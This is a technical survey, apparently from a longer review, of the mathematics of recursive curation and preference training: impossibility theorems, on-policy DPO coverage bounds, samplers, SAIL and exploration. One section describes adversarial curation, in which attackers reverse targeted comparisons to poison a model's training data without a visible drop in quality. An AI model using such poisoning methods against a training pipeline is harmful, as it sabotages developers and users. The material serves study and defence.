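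The experiments are inconclusive. In the first, the outputs were points in a plane, and each side preferred points inside its own circle. When the circles were separate, the points ended up in the part of the owner's circle that the public preferred, as the theorem predicts. But the owner kept 100 of at least 1,000 points per round while the public kept 50 of 200, so the owner may have won because it chose more strictly, not because it chose first. In the second, the two sides scored sentences from the small language model GPT-2 by length. When their preferences were incompatible, the length settled at around four words. According to the setup description, the owner wanted one to three words and the public five or six, so four would be a compromise, which the theorem excludes. But according to a figure caption, the owner wanted three or four, which would fit the theorem.

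The paper's main result is an impossibility theorem. If A_O and A_P differ, the loop cannot satisfy these three conditions together:

- Full coverage: outputs that only the owner ranks highest and outputs that only the public ranks highest both keep some minimum probability in the long run.
- Symmetric influence: swapping r_O and r_P leaves the final distribution unchanged.
- Independence of the start: any two initial models that give every output some probability lead to the same final distribution.

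Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose whether to give up full coverage, symmetry or independence from the initial distribution. Their other theorems do not support this, because full coverage already fails whenever the two sets differ, and giving up symmetry or independence would not restore it. Under the repaired update with large pools, the impossibility theorem is true, but its short proof does not use symmetry. Full coverage requires at least two surviving outputs, and curation preserves the ratio between their probabilities, so the final distribution depends on the initial one.

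### Users who disagree

The paper's abstract states the impossibility more broadly, for every recursive curation mechanism based on Bradley–Terry choices. In that form it is false, because curators need not act one after the other. Suppose that users with score r_1 pick a share a_1 of the training set and users with score r_2 pick the remaining share a_2. The factors of the two groups are then averaged instead of multiplied. With large K, one round multiplies the probability of x by

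a_1·e^(r_1(x))/E_t[e^(r_1)] + a_2·e^(r_2(x))/E_t[e^(r_2)].

A group that the current model serves badly has a small average in its denominator, so its favourites get a larger boost.

A second paper by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proves that curation with several reward functions can preserve variety without any real data. Under certain conditions, the model converges to a stable distribution that covers competing high-scoring regions. This distribution is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises a weighted product of the parties' benefits. The formula above shows how such a product can arise. The factor for x is the derivative of

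a_1·log E[e^(r_1)] + a_2·log E[e^(r_2)]

with respect to the probability of x. The loop can come to rest only where shifting a little probability between the surviving outputs no longer changes this sum, which is the logarithm of a weighted product.

In an example with two outputs, A and B, e^r is 3 for A and 1 for B in the first group, and the reverse in the second. If the first group makes 60% of the choices, the model settles at 70% A and 30% B. If it makes 75% or more, B disappears. If the groups make equal shares of the choices, the model settles at an even split from any start that includes both outputs, which satisfies all three conditions of the impossibility theorem. Three-way choices are enough for this result, but two-way choices are not, because A then wins exactly half of its comparisons with B and the model keeps the proportions it started with.

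Zhao and colleagues model disagreement differently, by adding an independent random term ε(x) to each candidate's score. With unlimited K the random terms average out, and the loop behaves as if the score were

r(x) + log E[e^(ε(x))].

If ε has the same distribution for every output, this only adds a constant and the single-chooser results carry over. Otherwise the loop favours outputs that divide opinion. Suppose A always scores 0, while B scores 1 or −1 with equal chance in each judgement. The odds of B against A grow by a factor of 1.54 every round, and from an even start B reaches 90% after five rounds, although its average score is no higher than A's. If the disagreement is instead a lasting difference between people, with half the users always liking B and the other half always disliking it, the averaged factor applies and the model settles at half A and half B.

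Users of other products can also interfere if models train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that interactions between such models can weaken or even reverse the benefit of curation. In a simple example, two models each produce A and B equally often, and their users choose honestly but have the opposed tastes of the two groups above. With large K, A makes up 75% of what the first model's users pick and 25% of what the second model's users pick. If the first model trains on equal parts of both, A stays at 50%. If 70% of its training data come from the second model's users, A falls to 40%.

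### Dishonest curators

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make misleading choices on a competitor's platform. A share m of all choices follows a hostile score r̃, and the rest follow the honest score r. This is again an average of two factors, except that one group wants the product to fail. With unlimited K, their update implies that the average of e^r changes in one round by exactly

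(1 − m)·Var[e^r]/E[e^r] + m·Cov[e^r, e^r̃]/E[e^r̃].

The first term is the gain from honest choices. The second has the sign of the covariance, which measures whether the hostile users tend to favour the same outputs as the honest ones. If the covariance is positive, the average keeps rising. If it is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise, but it falls only when the second term outweighs the first.

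For finite K, Wei and Zhang give a lower bound that divides the covariance by the smallest value of e^r̃. This makes the bound too high when the covariance is positive. In the earlier example of two equally probable outputs with e^r equal to 1 and 3, if the hostile users share the honest users' tastes, the gain with two-way choices is still 0.25, but the bound is greater than 0.25 whenever m exceeds one quarter.

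In the same two-output example with large K, attackers whose tastes are exactly reversed must make more than a quarter of the choices to stop the better output from taking over. Attackers who always pick the worse output do more damage. With 20% of the choices, they hold the better output at 70%.

The model did considerably worse in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The simulated users scored the ten image classes from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 25,000 went into the next training set, and the attack reversed 20% of the comparisons. When the reversed comparisons were random, the model still produced a reasonable number of airplanes and cars, although results varied a lot between runs. When the attackers chose the comparisons whose reversal would do the most harm, the average score fell round after round, and the model ended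 up producing mostly low-scoring classes, such as horses and ships.

20% was enough, probably because a reward model selects the images. If reversed comparisons distort its scores, they affect the selection of many images at once, whereas m in the theory counts separate choices. The damage took time to build up. After one round, the average score was between 5.47 and 5.65 under the targeted attacks, compared with 6.36 under honest curation. An even mixture of the classes scores 5.5, so at first the attacks did little more than cancel the benefit of curation. Image quality did not decline noticeably, so a developer who monitored only quality would probably have missed the attack.

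Adding real images brought the class proportions closer to those of the original dataset, but not to those that users preferred. Real data limit how much attackers can degrade the model, but contain no information about what users like. In the two-output example, if half of the training data are real and evenly split, the better output's share cannot fall below 25%, but only honest choices can raise it above 50%. Wei and Zhang also state a lower bound for this mixed case, but it cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to r̃ changes the bound without changing anyone's choices.

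Another possible defence is to filter out unusual choices. Wei and Zhang warn that this may remove the genuine preferences of minorities, and that attackers can pick reversals that are hard to detect.

### Tastes that follow the model

Even honest users may change their minds because of what the model shows them. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that people who write with an opinionated AI assistant shift their own views. In their model, each output x has a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, and the users share a taste vector w of length at most 1. The score of x is τ·⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where the inner product measures how well the output matches the users' taste and τ sets how sharply they choose. The model trains on the same mixture as before, with a curated share s, except that users now choose by their current taste. That taste then moves at speed b towards the average of what the new model produces:

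w_{t+1} = (1 − b)·w_t + b·E_{t+1}[φ(x)].

This equation assumes that exposure always increases liking. If people instead tire of outputs they see often, it should be harder for any one output to take over.

Without reference data (s = 1), every output can be an end point. If the model produces only x and the users' taste equals φ(x), neither changes again, so n outputs give at least n equilibria. The lock-in theorem shows that these equilibria attract nearby states if no other output has the same features as x. Let γ be the smallest lead that x has over any other output when w = φ(x), before multiplying by τ. If the initial taste is within γ/4 of φ(x) and the total probability of the other outputs is small enough, that probability shrinks geometrically to zero.

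The proof considers one round of the feedback loop. Two feature vectors are at most 2 apart, so moving the taste by γ/4 reduces the lead of x by at most γ/2. Since a lead of at least γ/2 remains, curation lowers the odds of the other outputs by a fixed factor. The model's average features then stay close to φ(x), which keeps the users' taste close as well, so the same argument applies in the next round.

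However, the theorem requires a large initial advantage. For outputs with unrelated features (γ = 1) and τ = 1, the rivals must together have less than 12.5% of the probability if K is unlimited, and less than 4.7% if K = 2. Smaller leads can also be enough. If there are only two outputs and their features are unrelated, one that leads in both probability and taste always wins.

When the model and the users favour different outputs, the speed at which tastes change can determine which output wins. Suppose A has 10% of the probability and B has 90%, but users slightly prefer A, with w = (0.6, 0.4). Let τ = 1 and K be unlimited. With fixed tastes, A would eventually take over. If tastes move 10% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, A reaches only 13%. After three rounds users prefer B, and B takes over. If tastes move by 1% per round, as in the main experiments of Wei and colleagues,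 A wins. In their image experiments, varying this speed mainly changed how fast tastes drifted.

With enough reference data, the loop has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any start. To prove this, Wei and colleagues bound how much one curation step can magnify small differences. A difference between two models, measured in total variation distance, grows by a factor of at most

L_p = 2e^(2τ)·(2 + e^(2τ)),

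and a difference between two tastes affects the curated distribution by at most L_w = 2τ·e^(4τ) times its size. If tastes are fixed, s·L_p < 1 ensures that any two models move closer together in every round. If tastes follow the model, the sufficient condition becomes s·(L_p + 2L_w) < 1. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109. The curated share must then be below 0.7% with fixed tastes and below 0.3% with changing ones.

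A case that can be solved exactly shows that these limits are far stricter than necessary. It has two outputs with unrelated features, an evenly split reference and unlimited K. If one output leads by a small amount y in probability, tastes adapt until they also favor it by y. Curation then raises the lead in probability to y·(1 + τ/2), and mixing in the reference multiplies that lead by s. The lead therefore shrinks to zero over repeated rounds if s < 2/(2 + τ). Larger leads grow by a smaller factor, so below this threshold the even split is the only equilibrium.

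| Sharpness τ | Proven limit on s, fixed tastes | Proven limit on s, changing tastes | Exact limit in the two-output case, changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| 5 | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 11 billion | 0.29 |

Even at τ = 0, where users choose at random and curation has no effect, the proof requires a curated share below one sixth. The main experiments use τ = 5 and curated shares of 10% to 67%, so the theorem covers none of them. But the class shares stayed nearly equal in the runs with 90% real data, which supports the theorem's conclusion.

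Developers can also steer the loop through the reference data, and here the tiny limits do not matter. Mixing guarantees each output x a probability of at least (1 − s)·p_ref(x), where s is the curated share, however users' tastes change. To guarantee a class 8% of the outputs when the curated share is 67%, a developer must give it 0.08/0.33, or about 24%, of the reference data. Wei and colleagues did this for four CIFAR-10 classes, which together took up about 97% of the reference set. After 20 rounds, each of the four made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the outputs. At the collection costs they assumed, this was about a third cheaper than using an evenly mixed reference set with a curated share of 20%, which also kept all four classes above 8%. An evenly mixed reference set with a curated share of 50% cost slightly less, but all four classes fell below 8%.

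## Proofs for limited data: what fresh comparisons gain in each round

With unlimited comparisons, one exact round of DPO finds the target policy, so a second round with the same reference adds nothing. When comparisons are limited, the developer can either collect them all on outputs of the starting model, or collect some, retrain, and generate the next pairs with the improved model. Kim and colleagues prove that the second plan can need far fewer comparisons. Their analysis keeps π_0 as the reference throughout, so only the source of the compared outputs changes.

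### Coverage for linear policies

The proof concerns the linear policies from the first section, π_θ(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(θ·φ(y)), with d features. The feature vector φ(y) has length at most 1, and the weight vector θ has length at most R. Setting θ = 0 gives the starting model, and some θ⋆ gives the target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the outcome of a comparison then depends only on the difference φ(y) − φ(y′). If the sampled outputs hardly differ in some feature, comparing them reveals almost nothing about that feature's weight.

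Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage through variances. The coefficient C is the smallest number for which the variance of every weighted combination of features under the target policy is at most C times its variance under the sampling policy. For example, suppose there are two outputs and a single feature that is 1 for the better output and 0 for the other. If the target produces the better output half the time, the feature's variance is 0.25. If the sampler produces it once in a thousand draws, the variance is about 0.001, so C is about 250.

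Let C(r) be the largest coefficient among all policies whose weights lie within distance r of θ⋆. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r), though it may be much smaller. The starting model can be as far as R from the target, so C(R), written as C from here on, describes the worst possible start. The proof requires the square root of C(r) to be convex. If it is not, the results still hold with C(r) replaced by an upper bound whose square root is convex, such as e^(2r).

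### What the first model's samples cannot reveal

For the case where every comparison involves outputs of the starting model, Kim and colleagues construct a starting model for which any learning method has an expected error in θ of at least order √(dC/n) on at least one target, where n is the number of comparisons. Reaching an error of ε therefore requires at least about dC/ε² comparisons.

The construction has d possible outputs, each with its own weight. All the candidate targets give every output a probability of roughly 1/d, but the starting model generates one of the outputs only about once in dC draws. The candidates differ slightly, and only in the weight of that rare output, so only comparisons that include it help to tell them apart. Distinguishing two candidates at distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε² such comparisons, and the learner has to collect about dC comparisons to get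 one that includes the rare output.

The bound holds for any computation on the original data. It still applies if a developer fits a reward model to the first batch, generates new outputs and uses the reward model to label them, because those labels add no new information about people's preferences. The advantage of repeated rounds depends on collecting new labels from the true preferences in every round.

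### How the error shrinks from round to round

Suppose the current policy lies within distance r_k of θ⋆ and generates n new pairs. DPO is a maximum-likelihood fit, so with high probability the fitted win probabilities are close to the true ones on pairs drawn from this policy, with a mean squared error of order d/n up to a logarithmic factor. The next step converts errors in win probabilities into errors in scores. Where the logistic curve is flat because one output almost always wins, a tiny error in the probability can correspond to a large error in the score gap. The error in the scores also depends on how much the features vary among the sampled outputs. Multiplying by the coverage coefficient turns this into an error on the target's outputs. Dividing by λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the target's feature covariance, then gives the squared distance between the new weights and θ⋆.

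With ordinary Euclidean distance, the result is

r_{k+1}² = [52·e^(4βR)·d / (λ_min·β²·n)] · C(r_k) · log(9βRn/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The new error depends on the coverage of the current policy, not on that of the starting model. A smaller r_k means a smaller C(r_k), which makes the same number of comparisons more informative and reduces r_{k+1} further. Kim and colleagues call this coverage improvement. The policies end up in a sequence of shrinking regions around the target, and while the error is still well above its final level, each round reduces it by at least a fixed factor.

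This works only if the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer, which takes roughly C comparisons. Below that threshold the bound guarantees nothing. Constants, logarithms and the dependence on d and λ_min aside, the two plans compare as follows when β is about 1/R:

- Offline, with all comparisons drawn from the starting model, an error of ε takes about C/ε² comparisons.
- On-policy, it takes rounds of size max(R²/ε², C), repeated about ln(R/ε) times.

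For C = 1000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this means 100,000 comparisons offline and 10,000 on-policy (four rounds of 2,500). The next table uses the simplified recursion r_{k+1}² = (R²/n)·C(r_k) and assumes that C(r) grows exponentially from 1 at r = 0 to 1000 at r = 5.

| Round | Distance bound before | Coverage coefficient | Distance bound after 2,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1000 | 3.16 |
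| 2 | 3.16 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

If the developer spent all 10,000 comparisons on outputs of the starting model, the same formula would give a bound of only 1.58. (The theorem also requires the new distance to be at most 1/(2β), or 2.5 here, so the first batch should really contain 4,000 comparisons.)

The rounds need not be of equal size. The batch size needed to shrink the error by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². In the table, this ratio is 40 before the first round, 8 before the second, 4 before the third and 38 before the fourth, so the middle rounds need the fewest comparisons. If C(r) grows faster than r², a large first batch, shrinking middle batches and a large final batch reach the same error, and the first and last batches make up most of the total.

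### The factors left out

The simplified comparison makes the theorem look stronger than it is because it omits a factor of e^(4βR). This factor arises because the logistic curve is flat at large score gaps, and the gap between two outputs can be as large as 2βR. The factor is about 55 at βR = 1 but about 163,000 at βR = 3. Kim and colleagues remove it by taking β to be about 1/R, which amounts to assuming that scores are bounded.

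The eigenvalue λ_min is at most 1/d, and it is much smaller when features are nearly redundant or when the target concentrates on a few outputs. For instance, if a single output has 99% of the target's probability, λ_min cannot exceed 0.04. At βR = 1, the omitted factors together with the constant 52 multiply the required batch by at least 2,800·d², not counting the logarithm. Even with a single feature, the batches of 2,500 grow to more than 7 million.

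However, this comparison omits a factor that raises the offline requirement. The offline bound sets β = 1, while the on-policy bound takes β to be about 1/R. A smaller β makes the same difference in weights harder to detect from people's choices, so with β = 1/R the offline requirement also rises by a factor of R², to 2.5 million in the example. This is still below what the theorem requires on-policy. By a rough estimate, the proven on-policy advantage begins only when C is in the hundreds of thousands and ε is a few thousandths. The constants are probably far from tight, so the theorem is better evidence for how the two data requirements grow than for which is lower in a given project.

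### Two rounds with chosen outputs

Poor coverage hurts the on-policy loop in its first batch because that batch can contain only comparisons of the starting model's outputs. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with a second algorithm, which draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training.

The fixed half is based on G-optimal design, a classical method for choosing measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty about any prediction. If outputs differ in one feature that ranges from −1 to 1, the best design takes half of its outputs from each end. With d features, a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a design whose largest prediction variance, suitably scaled, is exactly d. Comparisons reveal only differences between outputs for the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues first find a design over the outputs for each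 prompt and then one over prompts. This raises the largest scaled variance from d to at most d².

In the first round, the designed half ensures that the new policy gives no output much less probability than the target does, so its coverage coefficient is a small constant. In the second round, that policy's outputs are informative enough to reach the required accuracy. Each round needs about dR²/ε² comparisons, regardless of C and λ_min. With ten features, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, each round needs about 25,000. Part of the improvement comes from a more lenient measure of error, which ignores directions in which the target's outputs hardly vary.

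The design is hard to apply because it requires a calculation over the possible outputs for every prompt, which is impossible for free text without some way to narrow them down. It may also select outputs that no model would normally write, and the assumption of linear scores has to hold for those too. The result is therefore a proof that two well-chosen rounds can be enough, but not yet a procedure for training a chatbot. Algorithms that explore deliberately are another approach to the same goal.

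### Learning from scores instead of choices

In many loops a reward model r̃ stands in for the annotators. Using it only to pick a winner throws away information, because it also provides the size of the gap. Reward distillation trains the policy on the gap directly, for example by minimising

( β·log(π(y)/π(y′)) − β·log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (r̃(y) − r̃(y′)) )²

over pairs generated by the current policy. A variant, preference distillation, uses the win probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the gap as a soft label in the DPO loss.

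Learning is faster without the randomness of individual choices. If the policy class can reproduce the reward model exactly, the learner finds a policy that fits every sampled gap. A policy that fits n random pairs perfectly can be wrong on only a fraction of order 1/n of all such pairs. For on-policy distillation, Kim and colleagues prove an error that falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for DPO, once the rounds have improved coverage enough. They measure coverage by average absolute deviations instead of variances. However, scoring more pairs does not remove the reward model's own error. For the linear policies of the earlier sections, distillation would not need rounds, because a modest number of exact gaps determines θ.

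REBEL is reward distillation with a moving reference, so its policy collapses onto the best output when each round is solved exactly. The developer can prevent this with either repair from the first section, by putting π_0 back in the loss or by subtracting from the score what the policy has already learned. For the second repair, Kim and colleagues replace β in the subtracted term with an adjustable calibration level β_c. If β_c is smaller than β, the loop needs more rounds and settles at the target for a KL weight of β_c instead of β.

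### Language-model experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO by training Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger Pythia reward model labelled the pairs. The win rate and the reward score kept rising over five rounds. A second model, trained for five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and then got worse.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a separate reward model. The table gives the win rate in percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. The starting model scored 32.0. Off-policy runs made three passes over the first round's data for DPO and preference distillation, and five for REBEL.

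| Method | Off-policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation, fixed reference | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL, moving reference | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Fresh outputs helped every method, adding 4.2 points for DPO after three rounds. But the on-policy runs also used three or five times as many labels, since the off-policy runs reused the first batch. The experiment matches the number of training passes, but the theorem concerns the number of comparisons. A fairer control would label as many new pairs as the on-policy runs did, but sample them from the starting model.

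REBEL declined after its third round, as the theory of compounding predicts, while the calibrated version kept improving. But the differences are small. REBEL lost 0.9 points from its peak, and the best calibrated score is only 0.3 points above that peak. The faster rate for distillation did not appear, as both corrected methods finished below plain on-policy DPO. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning stayed level or rose slightly.

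### How the choice of pairs affects optimisation

The theorems above assume that each round finds the exact minimum of its loss. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) instead study how many gradient steps DPO needs when the loss and its gradient are known exactly, and whether the choice of pairs matters. They give every output its own parameter, assume that scores lie between 0 and 1, and keep the reference fixed. They measure error as the difference between the true score gap of two outputs and the gap that the current policy implies.

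If pairs are sampled uniformly, the error after k steps is at most 0.588^k. A lower bound for three outputs with scores 0, 1/3 and 1 shows that uniform sampling cannot shrink the error by more than a constant factor per step. With a suitable mixture of pairs, the error is at most 0.5^(2^k − 1), so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with every step. After five steps, the upper bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the mixture.

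The difference again comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The gradient for a pair is the error in its win probability, which is approximately the error in its score gap times the slope of the curve at that gap. The slope is 0.25 for equal scores and 0.20 for a gap of 1, so a single step corrects some pairs more fully than others, and no step size suits them all. The remedy is to sample each pair in proportion to the inverse of the slope, which for a gap of x is

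2 + e^x + e^(−x).

The constant term corresponds to uniform pairs. The exponential terms correspond to pairs in which one output is drawn with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r), so a probably good output is compared with a probably bad one. With this mixture, one step of the right size cancels the error to first order for all pairs.

The true scores are unknown, so the practical version uses the scores implied by the current policy, β·log(π/π_ref), and has a slightly weaker bound of 0.611^(2^k − 1). In the framework of Shi and colleagues, ordinary on-policy DPO counts as uniform sampling, with the current policy replacing the uniform distribution, so it belongs to the slower class.

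The mixture reduces the number of gradient steps needed, but not the number of labels. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers bring the error down to about 14 times the noise level, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the inverse noise level. Reducing the error further takes more comparisons. Uniform sampling has no guarantee when gradients are noisy. The analysis also gives every output its own parameter, which is unrealistic for text because almost every response is new.

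In the accompanying experiments, all methods went through three rounds of the same pipeline, in which a reward model labelled the generated pairs. On a dataset of safety-related prompts, the test win rate against the reference model was 73.3% when both outputs were drawn from the reference model, 78.3% when both were drawn from the current policy, and 80.7% with the mixed sampler. On a set of general prompts, the figures were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%. Switching from reference samples to current samples raised the win rate by about five points, and this comparison is close to the control missing from the experiment of Kim and colleagues. The further gain from the mixed sampler was smaller, and on the general prompts it was within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also judged the results, so these win rates may overstate what people would notice.

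### SAIL and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

On-policy DPO treats the sampled pairs as fixed data when it computes a gradient, even though changing the policy also changes which pairs it will generate next. SAIL (self-improving alignment), a 2024 algorithm, accounts for this effect. It maximises J(θ), the negative of the DPO loss averaged over pairs sampled from π_θ, with π_0 as the reference. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines when gradient ascent on J(θ) reaches the maximum.

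Such a guarantee follows from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ·(J_max − J(θ))

for every θ under consideration. The gradient can then be small only where the objective is close to its maximum, so ascent cannot stall on a plateau or at an inferior peak. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, an exact ascent step of size 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). By the condition, this is at least μ/L times the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks geometrically.

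For the original objective, Wu and colleagues can prove the condition only close to the starting model, where β times the distance from it is below 0.174, which keeps all implied win probabilities between 41% and 59%. The log-likelihood of choices on a fixed set of pairs is concave in θ, but an average over pairs selected by the policy need not be. The selection adds a term with curvature of the wrong sign, and the possible size of this term grows as the policy moves away from the start. SAIL may still work farther out, but this argument no longer applies there.

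Their remedy is to subtract κ·KL(π_0‖π_θ). This is the reverse of the usual KL penalty. It averages over the reference's outputs and becomes large when the new policy gives very little probability to something the reference produces. For linear policies, its curvature is the feature covariance, which always has the right sign, so a sufficiently large κ outweighs the bad term and establishes the condition throughout the ball of permitted weights. Wu and colleagues show that reaching a gap of ε then requires on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) samples. Their main bound on the gap is useful only if L/μ is below about 1.6, but a companion theorem on the distance to the maximum avoids this restriction.

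The theorem requires a large κ, more than 20 if β times the radius of the ball is 1. Since J starts at −log 2 and cannot exceed zero, the regularised solution then satisfies KL(π_0‖π_θ) ≤ log 2/20, or about 0.035. In the three-output example, the ordinary target is 0.27 away by the same measure. A penalty strong enough for the theorem therefore keeps the model close to where it began. The experiments that best match the theory, which train only a model's last layer, use κ between 0.001 and 0.1. Even κ = 0.1 extends the proven region only from 0.174 to 0.184.

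The policy that maximizes SAIL's objective J also differs slightly from the usual target, π⋆, so a method that converges to the maximum of J does not quite reach π⋆. J increases when choices are easy to predict, and a comparison between two copies of the same output is a coin flip, so the policy can raise J by generating a more even mix of good and bad outputs. With two outputs, a starting policy that gives each the same probability, β = 1 and a score gap of 1, π⋆ gives the better output a probability of 0.73, but J is highest when that probability is about 0.69.

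In practice, the extra penalty mostly raised win rates. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model trained on general instructions, the win rate was 22% with DPO, 23% with SAIL and 34% with the reverse-KL penalty. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, the win rate rose from 15% to 30%, but losses also rose from 25% to 30% as ties became rarer, and the average score relative to the preferred answers fell slightly.

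## Proofs for learners that explore

An on-policy loop learns only about outputs that its own model produces. In the analysis of Kim and colleagues, the first batch therefore needs roughly C comparisons when the starting model has poor coverage. Their two-round alternative selects outputs by a separate calculation for the same reason. Another option is to make the learner explore by steering it towards outputs whose scores are still uncertain.

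### When the first model almost never produces the best output

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong without exploration. There are two possible outputs, a good one with score 1 and a poor one with score 1/2. Suppose the starting model π_0 produces the good output with probability 0.001 and β is about 0.018, so the target policy almost always produces the good output. The learner runs online DPO with π_0 as a fixed reference. In each round, it draws two outputs from its current policy, obtains one comparison and refits the policy to all comparisons so far.

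In the first round, the learner almost certainly draws the poor output twice. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy, so the pair provides no basis for moving away from π_0. After 500 rounds, the learner has drawn 1,000 outputs, and the probability that none of them was good is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Until the learner draws the good output, its policy scores 0.37 below the best possible value of the penalised objective.

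If the good output has probability ε, the learner can waste about 1/(2ε) rounds. Xie and colleagues set ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which gives a lower bound of ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. This is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01, and the result does not apply above β = 0.087. The scores here differ by 1/2, and the bound depends on the size of that gap relative to β. The same conclusion holds for iterative DPO, which collects larger batches, and for offline DPO.

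This bound applies to particular algorithms, and another learner could need far fewer labels. It could ask annotators only about pairs of outputs that differ. It would have an even chance of seeing the good output after about 700 draws from π_0. The good output wins only 62% of comparisons with the poor one, but a majority vote over just over 40 comparisons identifies it with 95% reliability.

The draws themselves are harder to avoid. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count them separately from the requests for feedback, which in their setting is a numerical score. They let the learner sample from π_0 and from any linear policy built on it, and assume scores in a range of 1. If there are Y possible outputs, then in the worst case any such learner must either request at least Y/8 scores or draw a number of outputs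 of at least the order of

min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) },

where d is the number of features and C is the largest ratio between the target's probability for an output and π_0's.

In the proof, one excellent output is hidden among many ordinary ones. The learner can draw from π_0 about C times until that output appears, or it can guess weights θ that make it likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. For two outputs the theorem guarantees nothing, because Y/8 is less than one. For text, Y is so large that requesting Y/8 scores is impossible, so only the bound on draws matters. That bound can be weak even when C is large. At β = 0.1 with 1,000 features, the last two terms both equal e^5, so the theorem guarantees only that the learner needs on the order of 150 draws, however large C is.

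### Many draws, few labels

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that handles poor coverage by drawing more pairs instead of having more pairs scored. It first draws many pairs from π_0 and requests scores only for pairs whose feature differences are unlike those of pairs already scored. The number of scored pairs stays below a limit that depends on d and β, however many pairs the algorithm draws.

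It then alternates between fitting the scores and collecting new ones. To generate an output, it draws from π_0 and keeps each draw with a probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the estimated score relative to a comparison output. It sets this estimate to zero in directions that the scored pairs do not cover. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the permitted shortfall ε is less than β, the algorithm needs on the order of d²/(βε) scores, up to logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficient affects only the number of draws.

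A developer can carry out all of these steps for a language model with fixed features, such as one in which training changes only the last layer. Generating responses after training also takes extra computation, because the final policy, too, draws outputs and discards some of them. With C = 1000 and a 5% chance of failure, the published procedure draws about a million outputs to estimate the normalising constant for a single response.

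Much of this overhead comes from treating a whole response as one choice. If the target doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens, C is 2^20, or about a million, even though each token's ratio is only 2. Foster and colleagues describe a multi-step version whose overhead depends on the token ratio instead. This version requires the target to be a linear policy at every token, and linear scores do not guarantee this.

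### Bonuses for uncertain outputs

The classical principle for exploration is optimism, which means treating uncertain outputs as if they were as good as the data allow. The learner then either produces a good output or gets feedback that corrects its estimate. Algorithms usually implement optimism by adding to the estimated score a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates.

For linear scores θ·φ(y), the uncertainty about a pair with feature difference z = φ(y) − φ(y′) is

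u(z) = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), with Σ = λI + Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ,

where the sum runs over past comparisons and λ is a small constant. After n comparisons along one direction, each with a difference of length 1, the uncertainty in that direction is 1/√(n + λ). A learner can therefore meet unfamiliar pairs only so often. With ten features, λ = 1 and differences of length at most 1, u exceeds 0.5 in at most 228 comparisons, no matter how long the loop runs. Counts of this kind replace the coverage coefficient in the proofs.

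*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* uses this uncertainty to choose a second policy. In each round, the main policy maximises the penalised objective for the scores fitted so far, without any bonus. The second policy, called the enhancer, maximises its uncertainty relative to the main policy, subject to

β·KL(enhancer‖main) ≤ uncertainty,

where the right-hand side includes a scaling constant. The enhancer can thus move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. Annotators compare one output from each policy.

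This algorithm needs on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce the shortfall to ε over about d·log d rounds. Here γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the logistic curve at a score gap of B, the maximum length of θ. Ignoring constants, ten features with B = 1 and ε = 0.1 require 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons each, or 930,000 in total. The bound does not depend on the coverage of π_0. If π_0, rather than an enhancer, supplies the second outputs, the proof requires an earlier dataset that covers the target. In both cases the guarantee holds for the main policy from some round, not necessarily the last one, so the developer has to use validation data to pick it.

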